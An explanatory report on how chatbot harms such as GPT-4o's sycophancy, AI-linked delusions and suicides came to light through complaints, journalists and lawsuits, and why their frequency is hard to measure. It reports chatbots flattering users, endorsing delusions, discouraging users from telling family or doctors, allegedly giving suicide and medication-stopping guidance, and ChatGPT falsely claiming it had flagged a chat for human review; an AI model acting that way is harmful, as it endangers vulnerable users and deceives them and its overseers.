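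OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay was therefore about three days at most, compared with an average of 50 days in the private example above.

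OpenAI said afterwards that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. But Altman had that day told his followers on X that GPT-4o's personality had improved. His post probably helped users realise that the flattery came from a change affecting everyone, a clue that the Israeli patients whose thyroid medicine changed did not have.

### Why testing before launch missed it

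In part of GPT-4o's training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

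The new version then went through four kinds of checks:

- **Offline evaluations.** OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the launch process.
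- **Safety evaluations.** These could block a launch, but they mostly tested what a malicious user could do with the model. They also covered questions about suicide and health. A well-meaning user with a bad business idea fell outside both categories.
- **User comparison tests.** In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. People liked the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were also more likely to come back to it daily. The test therefore counted the effects of flattery as an improvement.
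- **Expert testers.** Staff who spent time talking to the model thought it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clearly testers identified the fault. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it validated users with over-the-top language, and they created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the general risk for some time. Either way, some employees had noticed a problem before the update reached most users.

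OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, three years before the update.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback removed the most blatant flattery, but ChatGPT was still sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that staff called GG. It went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company called GG "more balanced", but Altman had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates.

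The two faults also overlapped. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the April update endorsed delusional statements as well as bad ideas. Fixing the flattery could therefore have led OpenAI to the more serious problem, and its explanation in early May mentioned mental health and emotional reliance as possible concerns. But once OpenAI restored GG, the earlier version, users who had complained about being called geniuses had less to complain about, and people with delusions could continue their conversations.

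### The emails of March 2025

By then OpenAI had received a warning. In March, Altman and other company leaders got an influx of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar".

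The detection delay arguably ended in March, when Altman saw the emails. But the senders were enthusiastic, not reporting a fault. OpenAI's leaders could see that something had changed without knowing that people were being harmed, or how many.

The harm may have begun much earlier. Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* reports on John Jacquez, a Californian with schizoaffective disorder who sued OpenAI in January 2026. He claims that ChatGPT contributed to a psychotic episode that put him in hospital in September 2024, six months before the emails. El Financiero's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that occasional stories of deluded chatbot users had appeared for years before the number rose sharply in the spring of 2025. GG cannot explain cases from before its release, though it may have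 made the problem more common.

### What OpenAI was looking for

OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child sexual abuse material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. But its software was labelling some messages about self-harm, including Adam Raine's.

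OpenAI had other reasons to check whether its models could harm distressed users. In 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's language model, OpenAI employees noticed that distressed users said they needed their chatbot companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

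OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had also studied heavy users. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more. The findings appeared in March, the same month as the emails. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks from very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not pursue the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

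The work with MIT also produced classifiers that could detect some of the behaviour. They date from March 2025, and OpenAI had not committed to using them, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later tried them on 200 messages from the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. The classifiers rated more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming that Brooks was unique, Futurism reports.

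These scores suggest that OpenAI could have found Brooks's conversation automatically. But Adler chose a conversation he knew had gone wrong. To judge how useful the classifiers would have been, OpenAI would have to know how often they flagged harmless chats, and a model as agreeable as GPT-4o might have triggered them constantly.

Brooks also reported the problem himself, after a delusion that lasted about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation. Once he had realised what was happening, ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as "a high-severity incident", which it had no means of doing. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including extracts from the chats. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports Adler's finding that the replies were largely generic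 and included advice about personalisation settings. Support never passed the case to the company's trust and safety team, so his complaints would not count towards the reporting probability. A user who believed ChatGPT's claim to have filed a report might not have written to OpenAI at all.

### How journalists found the cases

Kashmir Hill, one of the two Times reporters, began receiving similar emails in March. Strangers wrote to her about grand discoveries and said ChatGPT had told them to contact her. Hill says in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025) that she had received odd messages for decades, but never any prompted by a chatbot. When users asked ChatGPT what to do with their discoveries, it advised them to tell the world and gave them lists of journalists. In some of these chats it described Hill as "empathetic" and "grounded", according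 to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*.

After about a month of such emails, Hill began calling the senders and asking for transcripts. In *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain, she recalls that some had moved on after one strange night, while others still believed what ChatGPT had told them and became angry when she questioned it. The conversations followed a similar course even though the delusions varied.

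The Times published Hill's first story about them in June, and Longreads (2025) was recommending it by June 17. That was about three months after the emails reached Altman and nine months after Jacquez's first alleged hospital stay. The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of publicly available chat logs in early August. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* calls it the first in-depth investigation of the subject in the mainstream press, although Hill's story was about two months older. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that posts about "AI psychosis" had gone viral by August 21. The phrase gave users and families a name for what they had seen, though it is not a medical diagnosis.

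By late November the Times had uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had been hospitalised and three had died. Hill found her early cases through emails she received, though not necessarily all 50. Cases found this way do not show how common such crises are, because somebody had to survive the episode or lose a relative, connect it with ChatGPT, and be willing to talk to a reporter. They also do not establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis.

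The true number of cases is probably much higher. Bloomberg Businessweek's reporters interviewed 18 people who had experienced chatbot delusions or were coping with an affected relative, and El Financiero reported that most of their cases had not been public before. If separate searches keep finding new cases, many others have probably not been found. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reported in May 2026 that support groups for people with such experiences had more than 300 members.

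In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. On October 27, about seven months after the emails, it published its first measurements, including an estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI took the sample after releasing GPT-5, so the estimate does not show how common such signs were in the spring.

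### Why the delays differed so much

Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in the last days of April could have run into the flattery. In the model above, if half of 1 million daily exchanges are flattering and one in 10,000 of those leads to a complaint, the first complaint would arrive within half an hour on average and the tenth within five hours, even though this reporting probability is a twentieth of the one assumed for private chats.

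Delusions affected a much smaller share of users, but rarity does not fully explain the delay. Even 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users would be 560,000 people a week, though many of them might have been unwell without it. People were also emailing the company's chief executive about their conversations. The delay arose mainly because neither the senders nor the recipients recognised these emails as evidence of harm.

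A user could recognise the flattery from a single answer, especially after asking a deliberately stupid question. The answer was funny and revealed nothing embarrassing about the user, so it was easy to post. A delusion built up over days or weeks and felt like insight to the person affected. Jacquez had recognised earlier delusions and sought treatment, but says he did not realise this time that he was getting worse. Many people have no earlier episode to learn from. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61 per cent of cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis.

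Usage figures were misleading for both faults, because flattered and deluded users may both come back every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, told Hill that to a corporation a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". OpenAI learned of the flattery from complaints within days, but had to learn of the delusions from relatives, journalists and people who had recovered.

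Privacy alone therefore does not determine the delay, but it probably mattered more for delusions, because a person who cannot recognise the problem depends on somebody else to do so. Other people help only if they are sceptical. Brooks told his friends about the formula, and they believed it too because ChatGPT had endorsed it. He began to give up the belief after he described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which had not been part of the earlier conversation and replied that the chance of the discovery being true was close to zero.

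## Deaths that came to light through families and courts

Allan Brooks could complain to OpenAI because he recovered from his delusion. When a user dies, someone else has to find the conversations and realise that they matter. This person has usually been a parent, who gets into the phone or account, reads the chats and shows them to a lawyer or journalist. The public learns what the chatbot wrote when the lawyer files a complaint that quotes it.

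### From death to lawsuit

The first lawsuit to blame a bodily injury on conversations with an AI chatbot was over the death of Sewell Setzer III, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). She alleges that the chatbot told him to "come home" after he expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it did not direct him to a helpline.

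Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who also used Character.AI, died by suicide three months before Setzer. Her parents did not sue until September 2025. By then Garcia's lawsuit and the Raines' had been in the news, which may have encouraged Juliana's parents to come forward.

Two of the cases from 2026 concern ChatGPT. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on October 27. Field's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026) reported the lawsuit that day. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had sued the company two weeks earlier. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the date of his death.

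| Person | Product | Date of death | First public account | Interval in days | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI | November 2023 | Lawsuit, September 2025 | 641–699 | Her parents |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 215–273 | His mother |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | April 11, 2025 | Lawsuit, August 26, 2025 | 137 | His parents |
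| Bowen Wan, 31 | ChatGPT | February 12, 2026 (reported) | Lawsuit, October 27, 2026 | 257 | Her parents |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | April 22, 2026 | Lawsuit, October 14, 2026 | 175 | His parents |

The table gives only months for the two Character.AI cases, so their intervals are ranges. If local news reported any of the 2026 cases earlier, the interval for that case would be shorter.

These figures count from the death, so they understate the disclosure delay. Habib's parents say that on March 30, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. Counting from that night, the delay was 198 days.

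The later cases seem to have come out faster than Peralta's, but the table cannot show that families now come forward sooner, because it includes a death from early 2026 only if the family has already sued. If the family of someone who died then takes as long as Peralta's parents did, the case will not come out until around the end of 2027.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for homework and other everyday tasks. After he died the following April, his father, Matt, searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or on social media, but found the ChatGPT conversations instead. Adam's mother, Maria, is a social worker and therapist, but she had not noticed his mental health getting worse. Neither had his friends or teachers, according to Greenbot's *ChatGPT gave teen suicide instructions before his death, lawsuit claims* (2025).

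No court has yet tested the allegations in the parents' complaint. According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT in December 2024 that he was thinking about suicide and asked about methods, and the chatbot gave him details. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. After he survived an attempt in March, it allegedly helped him hide the signs. It also allegedly advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt, told him he did not owe them his survival, and helped him write a suicide note. Adam and the chatbot exchanged up to 650 messages a day.

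The Raines blame these replies on the way OpenAI designed GPT-4o. They allege that the company built it to keep users engaged through constant validation and then rushed it to market. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, said the family would submit evidence beyond the chats that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's leading researchers, had quit over it.

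On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI was more combative in its formal answer on November 25. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it.

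Both sides may be describing the chats accurately. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. Arshad reports that the complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but a reply that urges someone to call a helpline may also mention suicide. Neither side's count shows what a typical reply was like or how the replies changed over the months.

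Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but the chatbot may still have made things worse. Users with such a history also have the greatest need for safeguards that work.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

ChatGPT allegedly discouraged Wan, as well as Adam, from confiding in others. Her parents say that GPT-4o drew up a schedule, which no doctor had approved, for her to stop taking her epilepsy medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* summarises their legal complaint, including their allegations that the chatbot told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed what she was doing. Her neurologist told the New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered taking her off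 the drug.

If these allegations are true, the chatbot made its mistake less likely to be discovered. The chance that misbehaviour in a private chat gets reported can therefore depend on what the chatbot advises the user not to tell others.

Habib's conversations were harder to recognise as dangerous. He had used ChatGPT for almost three years to ask about homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026, after deciding to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius, he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His family alleges that over the next three months it led him to Nietzsche and nihilism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death.

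His father, Charbel, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) also describes a painting by Mathias with a sentence on the back about the suffering of a "flourishing mind". A classifier would have little reason to flag a discussion of Greek ethics, whereas a father who has seen the painting can connect it to the chats. But a grieving parent, knowing the outcome, may also find significance in harmless remarks. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to compare the chats with those of other teenagers who read philosophy and came to no harm.

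The question Habib allegedly sent at about 2:10 AM on March 30 was much more explicit. His mother was asleep in the same house, and she says ChatGPT never warned her. OpenAI's alerts to parents could have reached her only if he had agreed to link his account to hers.

### When the chats never come out

Relatives may never find out that the user talked to a chatbot if nobody knows the passcode to the phone. The developer might still have the conversations, but the family would have to know which company to ask. If the user deleted the chats, the family won't find them on the phone, and the company may have deleted its copy before anyone asks for it.

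Relatives also have little reason to investigate some deaths. The medical examiner recorded Wan's death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and without the chat history, her parents might have had no reason to suspect anything else. Parents who lose a child to suicide are more likely to search for an explanation, so lawsuits probably miss a larger share of deaths that look like illness or accident than of suicides.

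In other cases, the person best placed to notice is among the victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he lived with, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had spent months confirming his paranoid delusions and assured him his "Delusion Risk Score" was near zero, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release from the estate's lawyers. A bank sued on Adams's behalf as the executor of her estate. Someone who dies without close relatives or an active executor may have nobody to bring a case.

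Even after relatives find the chats and take them to a lawyer, the public may not hear about the case for some time. In November 2025 two organisations behind most of the early lawsuits against OpenAI told a California court that they were investigating dozens of other possible claims. Lawyers already knew about these cases, but most were presumably still unknown to the public. If a company settles confidentially with such a family before it sues, the public may never learn of the case.

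### The Character.AI settlements

Garcia's lawsuit ended in a settlement, although her complaint remains public. On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reports. The terms were not public, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on young people's safety.

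A settlement can spare a family years of litigation over a child's private messages, but it also means that no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The families' lawyers may have seen internal documents, but without a trial they had much less opportunity to present them in public.

In May 2025, before the case ended, the court refused to dismiss Garcia's claims that Character.AI had a defective design and had failed to warn users. The company had argued that product liability law did not apply because its chatbot was a service. The court let the claims proceed where they concerned features of the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

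Lawyers disagree about the scope of that ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes it as a finding that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of those claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. At that stage, the court also declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

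### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the families suing OpenAI are now part of a single proceeding in California. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order dated February 3, combined twelve lawsuits, including those of the Raines, Brooks, Jacquez and the bank acting for Adams's estate. One judge oversees the preparation of all the cases, so that lawyers do not have to question the same OpenAI employee again for each one. The cases can still go to trial separately.

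OpenAI supported the arrangement, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The order paused every case until the court assigned a judge to coordinate them. The Raines, who had sued first, could therefore wait longer for a trial.

The proceeding included 19 lawsuits when the court chose lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

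Comparing the cases can reveal a pattern that no single family could find. In their petition for coordination, lawyers said the first eight cases all involved GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 or later. Five were about deaths. But the lawyers chose cases that supported their argument, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that the petition is a partisan document.

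Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court about three weeks after the bank had sued in state court on behalf of his mother's estate. OpenAI argued that the family was improperly pursuing the same claim twice. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that on April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused her son's suicide. His ruling did not address whether OpenAI was to blame for either death.

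The Tumbler Ridge attack has led to 41 lawsuits by survivors, victims' relatives, the province and the local school district. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them all (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). The company argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that it had no duty to warn the police. It also said ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a product, much as Character.AI had argued in Florida. That month OpenAI asked another federal court to dismiss lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

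State governments have also begun to sue. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14, the day Habib's parents filed their complaint. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. An attorney general can bring such a case without a bereaved family as the plaintiff, so these suits could help reveal harms that relatives never discover.

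None of these cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

### What the courts have brought out

Families can publish the chats they find, but to learn what the company knew, they rely on *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. The lawyers in the California proceeding expected to question at least 20 people from the company and collect terabytes of records for the first eight cases.

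Little of this material seems to have become public so far. The February order barred the parties from filing discovery motions until the court assigned a judge, and Garcia settled before trial. The public still knows about the deaths mostly from chat histories that the families already had, and about OpenAI's internal decisions largely from journalists and former employees.

The Tumbler Ridge cases have produced some new information about the attacker's account, mainly through the two sides' arguments. OpenAI said use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures support its argument that it could not have foreseen the attack, but outsiders cannot check them because OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full history sealed, saying that releasing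 the chats could affect the police investigation.

The province and the school district responded that sealing the history would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Their count is nearly three times OpenAI's, perhaps because the two sides are counting different things. The publisher of the Wall Street Journal has also asked the court to open the records, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for December 17.

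The plaintiffs also allege that the OpenAI investigators who reviewed the account in June 2025 found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police. In thirty complaints filed in September 2026, plaintiffs add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, had been involved in the decision. Internal messages and sworn testimony could settle the matter, but the public may never see them if the judge dismisses the lawsuits.

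### Product changes after the lawsuits

Both companies changed their products after families sued. The table lists the main changes, which were not necessarily responses to the lawsuits.

| Lawsuit | What the company did afterwards | Time after the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer's mother, October 2024 | Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line | Same week |
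| Peralta's parents, September 2025 | Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats | About six weeks |
| Raine's parents, August 26, 2025 | OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for long conversations | Same day |
| Raine's parents, August 26, 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | About a month |
| Raine's parents, August 26, 2025 | OpenAI said it would soon introduce a trusted-contact feature for adults | Six months |
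| Brooks and six other plaintiffs, November 6, 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app | 99 days |

The changes announced at once were probably under way before the lawsuits, because a company cannot develop much in a day. The companies may have learned that a case was coming from the families' lawyers or from reporters asking for comment. The later changes could have had several causes, including press coverage, pressure from politicians and the companies' own research. OpenAI had already released the less sycophantic GPT-5 nearly three weeks before the Raines sued.

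In some cases OpenAI had withdrawn the model before the family sued. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who had asked ChatGPT for advice about drugs, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot at first refused to help but began answering with a doctor's authority after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that when they sued a year later, the company replied that the version he had used was no longer available. OpenAI gave a similar answer about Wan. It had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after she reportedly died and more than eight months before her parents sued.

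These lawsuits came too late to speed up the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but they may still bring the families compensation or influence how OpenAI builds other models. Habib's parents' complaint is partly about a newer model, because his conversations in March and April took place after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app. If their allegations are true, withdrawing GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

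## What screenshots, viral stories and lawsuits show about frequency

By the end of 2026, newspapers and lawsuits had described dozens of people who came to harm during long conversations with chatbots, but that number does not show how often such harm occurs. The evidence also varies in quality, from a single screenshot to a court file with months of dated messages.

### From a screenshot to a court file

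Strange chatbot replies often become public through screenshots because these are quick to make and easy to understand. At best, a screenshot shows that the chatbot produced a certain output once. It could also be fake, since anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because the user may have cropped out an earlier message asking the chatbot to play a villain, or given it standing instructions that do not appear in the chat window.

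Other people can test a screenshot if they have the prompt, as they could with ChatGPT's praise for the plan to sell "shit on a stick". If they get a similar reply, the screenshot is probably genuine. A different reply proves little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If one reply in 100 is bad, someone who tries the prompt ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer may also have changed the model since. When a chatbot posts its replies publicly, readers can look up the original post unless somebody has deleted it.

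A full transcript shows what led to an alarming reply, including who first raised the idea and whether the chatbot objected. In Jaswant Singh Chail's case, for example, press reports tended to leave out the reply that he credited with stopping him, which appeared in the longer extracts.

Dates in a transcript can also show doctors how long a patient has been talking to a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur after a week without sleep. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had cold symptoms, a mild fever and a racing heart, and doctors tested her extensively for physical illness.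 The messages alone could not show how much each factor contributed. The doctors in another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

A legal complaint adds account records and sometimes message counts, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages that help their client, and the company then responds with other passages. Someone independent would have to read a random sample of the whole chat history to settle a dispute like the one over the Raine chats.

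The number of legal complaints is a poor guide to frequency too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, points out that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm. The California proceeding against OpenAI nearly tripled in size during 2026, perhaps because more people had been harmed or more families had learned they could sue.

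People can complain to the US Federal Trade Commission without a lawyer, but this seems to have brought in few additional cases. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter article published after the Raines sued, reports that the agency had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions or paranoia. Presumably few of the people affected thought of writing to a consumer regulator.

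### The cases that never become public

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. Because a case must pass every filter, their biases multiply.

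The table below uses invented numbers to show how much such filters can distort the apparent frequency of harms. It compares a mild harm, such as needless worry about an illness, that affects one in 1,000 of a chatbot's 800 million users with a severe one, such as a psychotic episode, that affects one in a million.

| Stage | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 800,000 | 800 |
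| Somebody connects the harm with the chatbot | 80,000 (10%) | 400 (50%) |
| That person can get at the chats | 40,000 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| They are willing to speak publicly | 800 (2%) | 100 (50%) |
| A lawyer or reporter takes up the case | 8 (1%) | 80 (80%) |

The public hears of ten severe cases for every mild one, although the mild harm is a thousand times as common. If the 80 severe cases come out over a year, that is more than one a week, and a reader could easily conclude that psychotic episodes are a common result of using the chatbot. The mild harm seems like an oddity, even though it affects as many people as live in a large city.

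Even with a complete list of cases, we would need the number of users to calculate how often they occur. Eighty psychotic episodes among 800 million users would be one in ten million. Eighty among the 80,000 users of a small companion app would be one in 1,000, which would be a strong reason to shut the app down.

### The base rate of suicide

Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021 (*Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*). The rate that year was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025).

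ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025. At the global rate, about 71,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 200 a day. Many would have used ChatGPT in their last week, and some would have told it how they felt. A conversation shortly before a death is therefore not evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

The figure is rough because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Small children, for instance, hardly use ChatGPT and very rarely die by suicide. But even at the lowest regional rate that Global Issues reports, 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean, the total would be 32,000 a year.

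The base rate does not show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by one per cent, about 700 more people would die each year. That is far more than all the deaths in the lawsuits, but the increase would be very hard to see in national statistics. A one per cent reduction would prevent about 700 deaths a year, but it would lead to no lawsuits, and most of the people saved would never know.

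The content of the logs can sometimes settle what happened to one person, which statistics of this kind cannot. Bowen Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. If the records show that she had not planned to stop before and then followed that schedule, the base rate would not explain the match, and the case for causation would be much stronger than if she had only told a chatbot she felt low. The user's own account can also help, as it did with Chail, though people are sometimes wrong about why they did something.

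A defendant can still argue that the user would have come to harm anyway, and a chat log can rarely rule that out. But the log can make the argument less plausible, for instance if it shows that the user was hesitating and the chatbot talked them out of their last objection.

Evidence that a chatbot contributed to one death also doesn't show that chatbots in general make people ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, argues that case reports on psychosis can suggest mechanisms, such as flattery reinforcing a delusion, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This seems right for patients in general, because case reports have no comparison group.

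### Conversations donated by users

Some researchers have collected whole chat histories to avoid relying on passages picked out by a journalist or lawyer. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. They recruited some through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Reporters had already investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events described in the chats.

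Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviours and used Google's Gemini model to check each message for them. When the researchers tested Gemini on 560 messages, its labels matched the majority human label 78 per cent of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages and were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent.

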